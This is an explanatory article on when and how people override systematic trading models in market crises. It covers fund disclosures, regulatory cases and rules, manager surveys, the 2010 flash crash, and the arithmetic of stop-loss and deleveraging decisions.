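# Human overrides of systematic trading models during market crises

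## How a systematic fund trades and where people can step in

A systematic fund, or quant fund, is an investment fund in which computer models following fixed rules normally set the positions. People choose the markets, write the models and test them. Once the models are live, people mostly watch, but they can still cut, change or stop the trading. Many of these funds are hedge funds, private pools of money for institutions and wealthy individuals that can borrow to enlarge their bets and can profit from falling prices. *Inside the Black Box* (Narang, 2024), a guide by an investor in such funds, cites an estimate of $445 billion for quantitative hedge funds in 2022, about 14 percent of all hedge-fund money. It also cites a 2017 count of about twice that, so the category is evidently loose.

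An override is a person's decision, made outside the model's rules, to have the fund trade differently from the model's output. The question of whether to override is most pressing in a market crisis, when the fund loses money faster than the model's past record would suggest. Fund managers faced it in 1998, in August 2007, in March 2020 and in several shocks since.

### One trading day

*Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management* (Fabozzi, Focardi and Jonas, 2008), a monograph based on interviews and on survey answers from 31 asset managers, divides a model-driven process into three parts. The input system supplies data and rules, the forecasting engine uses them to predict prices, returns and risk, and the portfolio construction engine turns the predictions into positions. Execution then sends the orders to market. The first edition of *Inside the Black Box* (Narang, 2009) divides the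 process slightly differently. An alpha model predicts returns, a risk model limits exposures that are unlikely to be profitable, and a transaction cost model estimates the expense of trading. Portfolio construction uses the output of all three.

A simple trading rule illustrates the stages. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, study a strategy that each day buys yesterday's losers and bets against yesterday's winners, expecting the gap between them to partly close. The weight of each stock is −(1/N)(R − M), where N is the number of stocks, R is that stock's return yesterday and M is the average return across all N stocks. Khandani and Lo apply the rule to thousands of stocks, but the example here uses four invented ones, whose average return yesterday was +1 percent.

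| Stock | Yesterday's return | Gap to the average | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | +3 points | short $75 million |
| B | +2% | +1 point | short $25 million |
| C | 0% | −1 point | long $25 million |
| D | −2% | −3 points | long $75 million |

Overnight, the input system loads the closing prices. The forecasting engine computes the gaps and reverses their sign, so that D has the best forecast and A the worst. Portfolio construction scales the weights until each side adds up to $100 million, and execution slices the orders into small pieces to trade more cheaply. When constructing portfolios, real funds also have to balance the forecasts against risk and cost, using either rules of thumb or an optimizer, an algorithm that searches for the best mix. According to *Portfolio Construction Models*, a chapter in a later edition of Narang's book, a fund that considers only opportunity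 risks ruin, while one that considers only trading costs ends up holding its positions indefinitely.

"Long" means the fund owns the stock. "Short" means it has borrowed the stock from a broker and sold it, and must return it later, so it gains if the price falls. Because the long and short sides are the same size, the portfolio is market-neutral. If all four stocks rise by 1 percent, the fund makes $1 million on C and D and loses $1 million on A and B. It can still lose money if the stocks it owns do worse than the stocks it has shorted, and Fabozzi and colleagues warn that the gap between the two can reverse suddenly.

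Leverage is the total size of the positions, long and short, divided by the fund's own capital. Under Regulation T, a US rule on borrowing against securities, this $200 million portfolio needs at least $100 million of capital, so its leverage can be at most 2:1. Securities dealers follow different rules, and Khandani and Lo note that in some conditions a dealer could support the same portfolio with $25 million, or 8:1. Suppose the fund has terms like a dealer's and puts up its entire $25 million as margin, the deposit a lender requires against the positions. If every stock moves 1 percent in the predicted direction in a day, the fund earns $2 million, a return of 8 percent, compared with 2 percent at 2:1 leverage.

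If every stock moves 1 percent the wrong way, the fund falls to $23 million, a drawdown (fall from its last peak) of 8 percent. Its long positions are now worth $99 million and its short positions $101 million. The total is still $200 million, so leverage has risen to about 8.7:1 without any trading. To get back to 8:1, the fund must close $16 million of positions by selling some of what it owns and buying back some of what it has sold short. This is called deleveraging, and most disputes about overrides centre on it.

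### Where a person can act

Narang's 2024 edition opens with a trader called John, whose strategy trades more than $1.5 billion of stock a day. John watches thousands of stocks for events that might require him to intervene, and otherwise lets the program work. *What Is a Quant?*, a section of the 2009 edition, describes human judgment as decisive in designing the system but generally limited in managing it day to day once it is live.

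Suppose stock D fell yesterday because a newspaper reported that its accounts were false. The rule uses only prices, so it responds to the fall by buying $75 million of the stock. An analyst who has read the newspaper can prevent this purchase at several stages, and the choice of stage matters more than one might expect.

The analyst could withhold D's data before the forecasts run. The average return of the other three stocks is 2 percent, so B is now exactly at the average and gets no position, while A becomes a $100 million short and C a $100 million long. Withholding the data has quadrupled the holding in C, a company about which the analyst had no opinion. Alternatively, the analyst could let the model run and veto the order for D at the end. The other three positions then stay as they were, but the fund has $25 million of long positions against $100 million of shorts. It is no longer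 market-neutral, and a 1 percent rise in all stocks would cost it $750,000, or 3 percent of its capital. The fund could hedge by buying $75 million of stock-index futures, which rise and fall with the market as a whole, but it would then hold something for which the model made no forecast.

Larger interventions also have side effects. A fund usually runs more than one strategy, and a manager can switch one off. If the fund also follows momentum, which means buying recent winners, that strategy may be long A while the other is short A. Switching off momentum after a bad week would then increase the fund's net bet against A. Scaling down the whole portfolio is cleaner because it keeps the long and short sides equal. Halving every position cuts leverage from 8:1 to 4:1, so a 1 percent loss on the positions costs 4 percent of capital instead of 8, and a 1 percent gain also earns 4 percent instead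 of 8.

Halting trading is in one respect the weakest intervention, because it stops new orders but leaves the fund holding $200 million of positions based on yesterday's forecasts. For a strategy meant to change its portfolio daily, those forecasts go out of date at once. A manager who wants to be out of the market has to trade to close the positions. The 2009 text of *Inside the Black Box* mentions a "panic button" that people at these funds tend to control, for use when markets behave in ways beyond the models' scope. The button is meant to reduce risk, so it has to do more than stop orders.

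### What counts as an override

Fabozzi and colleagues define an override narrowly, as a manager substituting his or her own forecasts for the model's. That definition covers the analyst who marks down D, but it fits a crisis badly because a manager who halves every position may have no forecast for any stock in the portfolio. The wider definition, any decision outside the rules that changes what the fund trades, covers both cases.

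An override also has to be distinguished from coded risk reduction and from a forced sale. On the morning after the $2 million loss, the fund closes $16 million of positions. If the program contains an instruction to hold leverage at 8:1, the cut is coded risk reduction, which the system makes by itself under a rule written beforehand. If the lender insists on one dollar of margin for every eight dollars of positions and the fund has no more cash, the cut is a forced sale, whatever the manager thinks. If neither applies and the manager closes the positions because the loss is alarming, the cut is an override. The orders are identical in all three cases. Khandani and Lo, who had no access to the funds' own records, infer that in August 2007 many funds cut their positions either voluntarily or because they had exceeded limits set by brokers and other creditors, but they could not determine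 which from market prices.

Oversight is the routine checking of the model's trades for errors or missing news, with the occasional trade pulled. An overlay is a standing layer of judgment that regularly adjusts the model's output, as when analysts review every forecast before the fund acts on it. One manager whom Fabozzi and colleagues interviewed said that an overlay adds something to the forecast and so can do damage, while oversight only checks it against reality. Pulling a trade is technically a small override too, but oversight is routine and limited, and it corrects for a specific error or piece of news. Some of the same interviewees also used the word "oversight" for their involvement in rare events such as those of July and August 2007, so a fund that reports only oversight in a crisis may have intervened much more than the term suggests.

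The remaining category is model revision, in which the fund makes a lasting change to the model and then follows the new version. A consultant in the same study preferred improving the model this way to adding a human overlay. A decision to leave the model alone, however carefully considered, is not an override, so a count of overrides leaves it out. Narang mentions an oil trader who chose not to intervene in his models, which turned out to be positioned correctly for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

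Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a risk committee lowers the fund's volatility target, the amount of fluctuation that portfolio construction aims for, from 10 percent a year to 5. All the positions halve, and the model still generates every order afterwards. If predicted volatility had doubled with the target unchanged, the program would have made the same cut by itself, and that would be coded risk reduction. When the committee makes the cut, the classification depends on how it was decided. If the committee lowered the target once, in the middle of a crisis and with no prior rule requiring it, the cut is an override, even though nobody changed an individual trade. If the committee resets the target every month according to its view of the world, it is running an overlay. If it had agreed a year earlier to halve the target whenever the drawdown reached 10 percent, and had no discretion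 to refuse, the cut is coded risk reduction.

A fund can override its model by changing the code. If a programmer removes a signal overnight only because of three days of losses, and restores it a month later, that is an override, even though it is formally a revision of the model. Ordinary revisions rest on continuing research, like the adjustments that John in Narang's portrait regularly makes as markets change. Often one can only tell the two apart afterwards, from whether the change lasted.

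When a lender demands cash, a fund has to sell, but it may still have a choice about what to sell. If it reruns portfolio construction with less capital and sells whatever drops out, it is still following its model. If a manager keeps favourite positions and sells the rest, or sells more than the lender asked for, that is an override within a forced sale. Selling because the manager fears a future demand is also an override, because nothing has forced the fund to sell yet.

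The last case is a broken program. If a faulty feed records D at a tenth of its true price and staff stop the resulting orders, they are restoring the rules as designed, which is an extreme form of oversight. But a fault and a very bad market can look alike at the time. One of Fabozzi and colleagues' sources said of the first week of August 2007 that "models seemed not to be working." If staff stop the program because they suspect a fault, find none and still keep it switched off, they are overriding it.

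### Why forbid overrides, and why allow them

The main argument for forbidding overrides is that back-tests don't cover them. Funds choose a model by back-testing it, which means applying its rules to past data and adding up what they would have earned. The result describes a fund that followed the rules every day. If managers set the rules aside whenever they are worried enough, the fund is trading a different strategy, one that depends on their worries as well as the model, and the back-test is no evidence about that strategy. No one can back-test the new strategy either, because there is no record of what today's managers would have felt on each day of the past twenty years. Jim Simons, the founder of the hedge-fund firm Renaissance Technologies, made the rule against overrides famous.

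How much this matters depends on how small the model's advantage is. John's strategy makes money on 60 percent of days. Suppose each winning day earns one unit and each losing day loses one. Over 250 trading days, the fund wins 150 times, loses 100 times and ends 50 units ahead. If a manager sits out 25 typical days, the fund gives up 5 units. If all 25 would have been winners, it loses half the year's profit, and if all would have been losers, its profit rises to 75. How far the result differs from the back-test's 50 units depends on how well the manager picks the days to sit out.

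Narang argues against interference mainly on grounds of discipline, not statistics. People are good at planning and poor at carrying plans out, he says, so a well-run firm lets a tested model work without "unnecessary, arbitrary interference." That wording allows for interference that is necessary and well reasoned. The back-testing argument rules out all interference, but it depends on back-tests being informative, and Fabozzi and colleagues point out that no back-test in finance is conclusive. Researchers usually test a model on the same history that gave them the idea for it, and there is only one history. A fund that forbids overrides is therefore choosing a strategy with imperfect evidence over one with none. In ordinary markets, that choice seems to need little defence.

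This is much less clear in a crisis, because the historical data contains few or no comparable events. Khandani and Lo point out that estimates drawn from a record without an extreme event cannot reflect the possibility of one.

The argument for allowing overrides is that people may know something for which the model has no data. Fabozzi and colleagues give the examples of timely private information and an early understanding of a market change that will show up in the model's estimates only much later. One manager they interviewed, whose firm does not let analysts override its quant funds, still saw the use of a second opinion before a big move, because a model might recommend shares in a German bank when an analyst knows that German banks are heavily invested in subprime mortgages, the risky American home loans behind the losses of 2007.

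Managers still make this argument. In *Quant funds reap gains amid volatile market* (2025), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, Jayendran Rajamony of Man Numeric, fund manager Man Group's quantitative stock-picking unit, said that some "very bold new policy thinking simply cannot be captured" by models, and that intervention was needed to manage the risk. One of the unit's funds had gained 18.7 percent during a half-year of tariff threats and sharp reversals, but the article doesn't describe any particular intervention, so the gain isn't evidence that intervening helped.

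The German bank and the tariffs are different kinds of missing information. The analyst knows a fact about one company that the model lacks and that points to one trade. In a market-wide fall, the fund's own losses are most visible to a manager, but the model's data already include the prices behind them. The missing-information argument then supports an override only if the manager knows something more, for instance that a large competitor is being forced to sell. Even people who favour human involvement disagree about whether anyone can use such knowledge in time. Some of Fabozzi and colleagues' sources thought judgment most valuable in extreme situations, while another said that an overlay in July and August 2007 would have been disastrous because the market was moving too fast.

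Anyone who steps in must also decide how much to cut. Bayesian statistics offers a consistent way to combine a person's prior judgment with data, but Fabozzi and colleagues observe that it does not provide a starting number when the event is unique. An analyst who is sure that D's accounts are false can reasonably set the position to zero. A manager who suspects that a new tariff will upset every pattern in the data has no comparable figure, and must largely guess whether to cut the portfolio by a tenth or by half.

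## What funds' rules allow and how often people use them

A manager needs authority to halve a portfolio in a crisis, and in the United States two kinds of public document describe that authority. A fund that sells shares to the public issues a prospectus. An investment adviser, the firm that manages the money, files a brochure with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, as Part 2A of its registration form, Form ADV. Lawyers write both documents partly to protect the firm if investors lose money, so they tend to claim wide powers for the manager. The documents are therefore good evidence of what managers are allowed to do, but weak evidence of how they use those powers.

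### What the documents permit

John W. Henry & Company (JWH), a Florida trend-following firm, explicitly reserved the right to override its programs, which bought futures contracts in markets that had been rising and sold them in markets that had been falling. In the 2003 prospectus of JWH Global Trust, a public fund with a $5,000 minimum investment, the firm said that it "may override computer-generated signals" at its sole discretion. It gave the example of illiquid or erratic markets, such as those during a holiday season, and warned that its discretion could help or hurt results.

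Elsewhere in the prospectus, JWH presents discipline as its main virtue. It contrasts itself with traders whose biases may affect their decisions, and it counts strict application of its signals among the most important parts of its process. According to the risk warnings, the firm would keep positions its programs indicated even if a pending political event seemed very likely to move prices against them. An investor could reconcile these passages with JWH's "sole discretion" to override its signals by supposing that it did so when trading conditions were bad, but not when it disagreed with a forecast. However, the prospectus doesn't make that distinction, and that discretion covers both cases.

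Position sizing may give JWH more discretion than the override clause does. The firm lists the size of positions relative to the account among the subjective aspects of its models. The deposit on a Treasury bond future was about 2 percent of the contract's face value, so with $100,000 of capital the firm could hold anything from one contract, worth $100,000, to fifty, worth $5 million. The program could signal "buy" in either case, but if the bond then fell by 1 percent, the account would lose 1 percent of its capital with one contract and 50 percent with fifty. Some of JWH's models varied position size by rule, so sizing was not entirely a matter of judgment. But whoever sets the overall size of positions can affect the results far more than someone who vetoes an occasional trade.

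The fund's sponsor, CIS Investments, also had a say. It split the money 40%, 30% and 30% among three JWH programs. With JWH's agreement, it could change the split or drop a program based on recent performance or its expectations for the economy. If the value of a unit in the fund fell below half of its highest previous month-end value, the sponsor had to close every position and suspend trading.

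Renaissance Technologies' *Form ADV* (2020) describes the computer as "merely an aid" and lists the circumstances in which staff intervene, despite the firm's reputation for not interfering with its models. The first circumstance, which is rare, is when the firm considers risk "substantially higher than that perceived by the trading models." This is a full override, because people act on their own estimate of risk instead of the model's.

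The second circumstance is the manual entry of corrections or updates to data or "operational parameters." Correcting a wrong price is oversight, but changing a parameter could be anything from a technical repair to a cut in the whole portfolio. The third is regulation, which could include a sudden ban on short selling like those several European regulators had just imposed when Renaissance filed the brochure in March 2020. The list is not exhaustive, because the firm adds that it may intervene in other exceptional or compelling circumstances.

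Renaissance Technologies may also adjust its funds' trading for a reason unrelated to crises. The firm runs its families of funds on separate machines, and one fund's trades can move prices against another. It periodically checks whether its Medallion fund is materially harming the others in this way. If so, it tries to solve the problem by adjusting the trading of Medallion, the other funds or both. The firm could have reason to do this even if each fund's model is working as designed.

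Two Sigma, another large New York firm, runs mostly systematic strategies but also some discretionary ones. In certain cases it expects to rely mainly or solely on human judgment, for example to pursue trades that its staff see as opportunistic. A discretionary strategy is not an override, because there is no model output to depart from, but it can have a similar effect. If a client's account holds both kinds of strategy and a person sells a stock that the model is buying, the account ends up with less of that stock even though nobody has changed the model's order.

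AQR's *Part 2A of Form ADV* (2025) includes no express override clause in its account of the firm's methods and their risks. AQR, a Connecticut firm that managed about $114 billion at the end of 2024, hardly needs one because it reserves the right to "add, remove, modify, overweight or underweight" any of its strategies or factors at any time. A factor is a trait, such as a low price relative to earnings, that a model uses to rank securities. A manager who expects cheap stocks to keep falling could therefore reduce the weight of that factor and let the model generate all the orders. Whether that was a model revision or an override would depend on whether the change stayed in place after the crisis.

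Some of AQR's strategies include judgment from the start. One looks for extremely undervalued securities using models and an overlay of what the firm calls a thorough qualitative review. Clients in the other strategies have to trust AQR to follow its trading methods, because the firm warns that these are proprietary and a client therefore cannot determine "whether they are being followed." AQR also need not notify clients or obtain their consent when it modifies a model.

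All four firms kept wide powers to alter what their models did, and none committed in these documents to reporting each use of those powers. The four are well known and not a representative sample, so more obscure funds may have stricter rules. Still, a firm can evidently be known for following its model and keep the right to depart from it.

### Why the law looks to the adviser

Renaissance Technologies reported regulatory assets of about $166 billion at the end of 2019 and said that it managed all of them "on a discretionary basis." AQR describes all of its clients' assets the same way. The term can apply to firms that trade by computer because here it means that the adviser can trade for a client without asking first, whether a person or a program picks the trades.

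AQR runs its own funds and also sends model portfolios to outside investment platforms, using the same or similar strategies for both. It calls the model portfolio service non-discretionary because the platforms decide whether and when to trade and may deviate from its recommendations. The same model can therefore be used for both discretionary and non-discretionary accounts, depending on who makes the final trading decision.

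*Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws* (Pittman, 2017) sets out the legal reasoning. Pittman, a lawyer who had worked at the SEC and later ran a quantitative adviser, argues that a model is a form of research and rejects the idea that models manage investors' money. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 places duties on the adviser, and in Pittman's view an adviser who acts on a model's output is in the same position as a traditional manager who acts on an analyst's report.

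An adviser must therefore answer for leaving the model alone as well as for overriding it. A manager who watches a model buy heavily into a bank that has just failed cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that the computer placed the order. Overriding is not in itself a breach of duty, since the adviser had the authority all along. Much probably depends on what the firm has told its clients. A firm that promised to follow its model without exception and then quietly halved its positions could have misled them, even if the override made money. This would help explain why firms describe their powers so broadly.

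Errors in the code are the harder case. In 2011, the SEC accused AXA Rosenberg, a large quantitative manager, of concealing a programming error. It described its actions against the firm and its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, as its first over an error in a quantitative investment model. Both settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and Rosenberg accepted a permanent industry ban and a $2.5 million fine. According to Pittman, many in the industry concluded that advisers were now liable for programming errors even if they had been careful.

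Pittman thinks such a standard would be wrong. He argues that building models is error-prone and that deciding whether to correct a flaw is an investment decision like any other, so quantitative managers should face the same standard of care as everyone else. He is not a disinterested party, since he and his former law firm had represented AXA Rosenberg. The cases settled, so no court ruled on the question. The two sides disagree about how strictly to judge the people behind a model, but neither suggests that the model itself could be responsible.

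### Who can change the code or stop the orders

If people are accountable for what a model does, it matters a great deal who can change it. In January 2025, the SEC charged Two Sigma with failing to address known vulnerabilities in some of its models. According to the SEC's order, employees had recognised by March 2019 that these could harm clients' returns, but the firm waited until August 2023 to address them. The SEC also found that Two Sigma had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which affected the firm's investment decisions for clients. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties.

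A rule against overriding the computer would not have prevented this. The firm followed the orders its altered models produced, so comparing the orders with the models' output would have revealed nothing wrong. The more strictly a firm follows its models, the more power it gives to anyone who can change them. This case involved access to the models rather than judgment in a crisis, but during a crisis a worried employee with the same access could cut positions without anyone approving an override.

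In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied to algorithmic trading firms since January 2018. A person designated by senior management must review any material change to a firm's live systems before the firm makes it. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Its compliance staff must always have direct access to this function or be able to reach someone who does.

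European law thus requires these firms to ensure that people can stop their trading programs. This power is narrow because a halt leaves the existing portfolio in place. The function is meant for emergencies, but the regulation does not specify how bad a market must be before a firm uses it, so each firm has to decide what counts as an emergency.

### What managers told surveys

Two surveys give some idea of how firms used their discretion. Fabozzi and colleagues surveyed equity managers in 2007, around the time of that summer's losses, and the Japanese investment bank Nomura polled quantitative managers in 2010. The surveys' main results seem to conflict.

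| Survey | Who answered | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabozzi and colleagues | 31 managers, 15 from the US and 16 from Europe | "The most effective equity portfolio management process combines quantitative tools and a fundamental overlay" | 68% disagreed, 26% agreed, 6% had no opinion |
| Nomura | About 28 managers, judging by the percentages | "Does a discretionary overlay have a place in the quant investment process?" | 79% yes, 21% no |

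The statement in the first survey is about the best process, while the question in the second is only about whether an overlay has a place. A manager who lets the model run for years, but wants someone to be able to step in when a war breaks out, could disagree with the first and say yes to the second. If the same managers had answered both surveys, at least 47 percent of them would have had to give this pair of answers, because 68 and 79 add up to 47 more than 100.

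The surveys also used the word "overlay" differently. The first asked about a fundamental overlay, which means analysts' judgments about individual companies, and some of the managers interviewed for it carefully distinguished this from oversight. Nomura's "discretionary overlay" is vaguer, and some respondents may have taken it to include an occasional check or an emergency cut in risk. Both samples were also small. In a poll of 28 people, one changed answer moves the result by almost 4 percentage points.

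Two-thirds of the participants in the earlier study said that they ran model-driven processes with only 5 to 10 percent discretion or oversight. This is the closest either survey comes to measuring frequency, but Fabozzi and colleagues do not specify what it is a percentage of. One head of quantitative equity described decisions as 95 percent model-driven and said that his team looks over the trader's list and pulls a trade if necessary, which suggests that his figure is more a rough impression than a count.

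An average like this can also hide the behaviour that matters most in a crisis. One fund might pull one order in every twenty as routine oversight, while another follows its model for nineteen months and switches it off for the twentieth. Both could truthfully report 5 percent discretion, but the second may have abandoned its model in the one month when the choice made a large difference.

The interviews suggest that some firms save their discretion for crises. Managers who came from academia or from index funds, which track a market, usually allowed little discretion, while those who had started as traditional stock pickers allowed a good deal, especially in rare market events. One manager said the firm's only overlay was on risk, where it allowed itself "a small degree of freedom." This resembles Renaissance's first ground for intervening, because the person adjusts how much the fund is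 risking and leaves the forecasts alone.

Day-to-day practice varied too. Some quantitative managers spoke to fundamental analysts before every trade, others only before their largest trades or when they knew of trouble at a company, such as turmoil in its management. At least one firm had given part of this work to software that scanned the news and flagged events. If people at such a firm catch fewer trades themselves, the firm isn't necessarily checking its model less.

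Clients may also influence how much discretion a firm keeps. Most of the consultants and rating firms that Fabozzi and colleagues interviewed thought that a fundamental overlay added no value. But one consultant was "not keen" on fully automated funds and wanted people involved before and after the optimizer ran. Another said that clients had no such worries. A firm selling to the first consultant's clients has a commercial reason to keep people involved, whether or not they improve returns.

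There are only hints that opinion was moving towards more judgment. In the earlier survey, 38 percent of respondents agreed that most quantitative processes were moving towards full automation and 38 percent disagreed. One executive expected the recent losses of quantitative funds to slow the growth of funds that mix models with judgment. In 2010, 73 percent of respondents to Nomura's survey expected a more general move towards that mix. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the difference in their results cannot establish a trend.

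Both surveys are also more than fifteen years old. Firms have since adopted machine-learning methods, which AQR warns are less transparent and have less of a track record on new data. The effect on overrides is unclear, because managers may trust such a model less in a crisis but may also find it harder to tell whether it has already taken account of what worries them. The headline questions in both surveys asked for opinions, and neither survey reports how many times its respondents had overridden a model in the previous year.

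### The pauses of 6 May 2010

Regulators got a more direct view of people taking over from programs after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share indices, already down about 4 percent, fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded. That September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published a joint study, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, based partly on interviews with trading firms.

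Trading paused in two ways that afternoon. At 2:45 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically halted trading in its main stock-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Rules determined when this pause began and ended, and it applied to everyone in that market.

The other pauses happened inside individual firms. Many had programmed their systems to stop automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation and decide when to resume. They told the regulators they had considered whether the prices were errors in the data, how much the firm had already lost, and whether its systems could handle the volume of orders. They also worried that exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving the firm with only one side of a hedged position. Some feared there had been a catastrophe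 they had not yet heard about.

Some firms resumed trading with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, or offered to trade in smaller amounts. Some traded by hand in a limited number of securities, and a significant number withdrew completely. With so few firms willing to trade, some shares changed hands at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

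The automatic stop was not an override, since each firm had written the rule in advance. The restart is harder to classify, because the firms had chosen to leave that decision to a person. As with a suspected fault in a program, waiting to check the data was oversight, but it became an override if the person stayed out of the market after finding the data sound.

This evidence applies only partly to systematic funds. Many of the firms that paused were market makers or high-frequency traders, which earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell and usually hold small positions for short periods. Such a firm can remove most of its risk by stopping trading, but a fund with a large portfolio would still hold its positions, and its managers would have to decide whether to sell into the same falling market.

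### Why nobody can count overrides

Regulators have investigated particular events and firms, but nobody routinely collects every case in which a person changed what a model would have traded. There is therefore no figure for how often people step in, and estimates based on published cases are subject to several kinds of bias.

The most basic obstacle to counting overrides is secrecy. Quantitative firms guard their methods because competitors could copy them, and a record of overrides would reveal something about both the models and the managers. Renaissance Technologies generally does not disclose its funds' positions to investors. JWH told investors that they were unlikely to hear of changes to its programs that it considered non-material. Even with a full list of a fund's trades, an outsider would still need to know which trades the model had generated.

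Survivorship bias also distorts the record, because funds that have closed do not answer surveys. Suppose 40 funds override their models in a crisis, which helps 20 and hurts 20. If 10 of the funds it hurt then close, a survey of the remaining 30 will show that overriding helped two-thirds of them, although it helped only half of the original 40. The bias can run the other way too. Some funds close because they followed a failing model to the end, and their absence from the record makes leaving the model alone look safer than it was.

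The published cases are also selective, because journalists write about famous firms and dramatic results, and managers have more reason to talk about an intervention that worked than about one that lost their clients money. Decisions not to intervene are especially easy to miss. Narang's oil trader, who left his models alone before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, appears in a book because the models turned out to be right. A manager who considered intervening on an ordinary bad day and decided against it would probably leave no record. Without those cases, nobody can tell how often people override a model when they have the chance.

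Even when a firm is willing to discuss its interventions, the number it reports depends on how it defines them. Renaissance's total might be large if it counted every manual correction of data, but might stay close to zero for years and then jump if it counted only the times staff thought the models were underestimating risk. A firm that markets itself as disciplined has a reason to prefer the narrower count and to describe the rest as risk management.

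A useful record of each intervention would contain the order the model generated, the order the fund sent, and the reason for the change, written down before anyone knew the result. The firm could then estimate what the fund would have earned without the override. Firms can already do something close to this, and some of those that Fabozzi and colleagues interviewed were planning to work out how much of their performance came from the models and how much from people. Clients might not see such figures. AQR says that it will generally not notify clients even of coding or data errors unless it owes them compensation.

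## When cutting positions helps and when it hurts

Most overrides in a crisis cut positions after the fund has lost money. Whether a cut helps depends on whether losses tend to continue or reverse, how much the sale costs, and whether a further loss would force the fund to close.

### Whether losses continue

A stop-loss rule sells a portfolio after it has lost a set amount and buys it back later. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, study a simple version that moves everything into cash if the sum of the portfolio's returns over a recent window falls below a threshold. It moves the money back after the portfolio's return in a single period reaches a chosen level. This is coded risk reduction, because the investor writes the rule in advance. But a person who made the same trades at the same times would earn the same return, so the arithmetic also applies to overrides.

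The investor's return with the rule differs from the return without it only while the money is in cash. Kaminski and Lo call the difference in average return the stopping premium:

stopping premium = q × (r − m)

Here q is the share of time spent in cash, r is the return on cash, and m is the portfolio's average return during those periods. Suppose the money is in cash 10 percent of the time, cash earns 3 percent a year, and the portfolio's average return during those periods is −7 percent a year. The rule then adds 10% × (3 + 7), or 1 percentage point a year. The loss that triggered the exit doesn't appear in the formula because it has already happened. It matters only if it helps to predict m.

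If returns are random, past losses don't predict future returns, and m is the portfolio's usual average return. Kaminski and Lo assume that this average is higher than the return on cash, since otherwise investors would have little reason to hold the portfolio. The stopping premium is then −q × π, where π is the portfolio's usual return above cash, so the rule always reduces the average return. If π is 8 points a year and the rule holds cash 10 percent of the time, the reduction is 0.8 points a year.

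For returns that trend or reverse, Kaminski and Lo use this model:

return this period = μ + ρ × (last period's return − μ) + noise

The average return is μ, and ρ measures how much of one period's surprise carries over into the next. If ρ is positive, losses tend to follow losses. If it is negative, they tend to reverse. The stopping premium divided by q is then roughly −π + ρσ, where σ is the volatility of returns. When ρ is negative, both terms are negative, and the rule tends to sell just before a rebound. When ρ is positive, the true figure is at least this high for reasonable settings of the rule, so the rule is sure to add to returns if

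ρ ≥ π/σ

The right-hand side is the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk. A better strategy therefore needs more persistent losses to justify leaving it. Both sides must cover the same length of time. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 0.29 monthly, which Kaminski and Lo still consider a significant hurdle for ρ.

In this test, ρ describes the fund's own returns, which may behave differently from the prices of the securities it trades. Even a trend-following fund's losses may reverse quickly.

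A manager in a crisis may argue instead that the market has entered a different state. Kaminski and Lo model this with a good state and a bad state, each with random returns. Moving to cash can then raise the average return only if the portfolio earns less than cash in the bad state. The bad state must also account for at least (μ₁ − r)/(μ₁ − μ₂) of the time spent in cash, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the portfolio's average returns in the good and bad states and r is the return on cash.

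For futures on the S&P 500 share index between 1993 and 2011, they estimate average returns of +22.3 percent a year in the good state and −39.0 percent in the bad one. If cash earned 3 percent, the required share would be 19.3/61.3, or just under a third. The worse the returns in the bad state, the less accurate the timing has to be, so a manager who exaggerates how bad things could get will justify a cut too easily.

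### When another loss would end the fund

Average returns don't account for the risk that the fund will fail before the recovery. Suppose a fund has $75 million of capital and $600 million of positions, a leverage ratio of 8:1. Over the next week, the portfolio will either gain 5 percent, with probability p, or lose 5 percent. The manager can hold the positions or halve them before the week starts.

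| | Capital after a gain | Capital after a loss | Expected capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | $105 million | $45 million | 45 + 60p |
| Halve first | $90 million | $60 million | 60 + 30p |

A manager who considers only expected capital should halve positions only if the portfolio is more likely to lose than to gain, meaning that p, the probability of a gain, is below 1/2.

Now suppose that lenders close the fund if its capital falls below $50 million, and that survival is worth another $60 million in future profits. A fund that holds its positions survives only if the portfolio gains, so its expected total is 45 + 120p million dollars. A fund that halves its positions survives either way, so its expected total is 120 + 30p. Halving has the higher expected total if p is below 5/6. If p is 0.7, the manager should cut the positions even though they will probably make money.

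Selling also costs something. If halving the portfolio costs $3 million, or 1 percent of the $300 million sold, the two thresholds fall to 0.4 and 0.8. More generally, halving wins if

p < (15 − c + V)/(30 + V)

where c is the cost of the sale and V the value of survival, both in millions of dollars. The formula holds as long as halving saves the fund and holding does not. That requires c to be no more than 10, because a fund that paid more to sell would fall below $50 million after a loss anyway. A manager who waits until selling has become very expensive may therefore pay for protection and not get it.

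A fund's survival can also be worth more to its manager than to its clients. The manager would lose future fees if the fund closed, while the clients could invest their remaining money elsewhere. If survival is worth $60 million to the manager and nothing to the clients, then at a p of 0.7 the manager gains from cutting positions, but the clients would be better off if the fund held them.

Halving its positions may also be more than the fund needs. If selling costs 1 percent, selling $125 million would leave exactly $50 million in capital after a 5 percent loss. When p is 0.7, this sale has an expected total of about $143 million, compared with $138 million for halving and $129 million for holding. But with the smaller cut, any loss above 5 percent would close the fund, so a manager who doubts the 5 percent figure has a reason to sell more.

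### What tests of stop-loss rules have found

Kaminski and Lo tested their rule on daily futures prices from January 1993 to November 2011, switching from US shares to Treasury notes after losses. Versions that reacted to a few days of losses mostly reduced returns. Versions that reacted to losses over months did better, and one raised the annual return by 1.5 percentage points and cut volatility by 5 percentage points. However, the analysis left out trading costs, and the money went into bonds instead of cash. The test also assumed an investor who held the share index, and losses in the index may persist more or less than those of a market-neutral fund.

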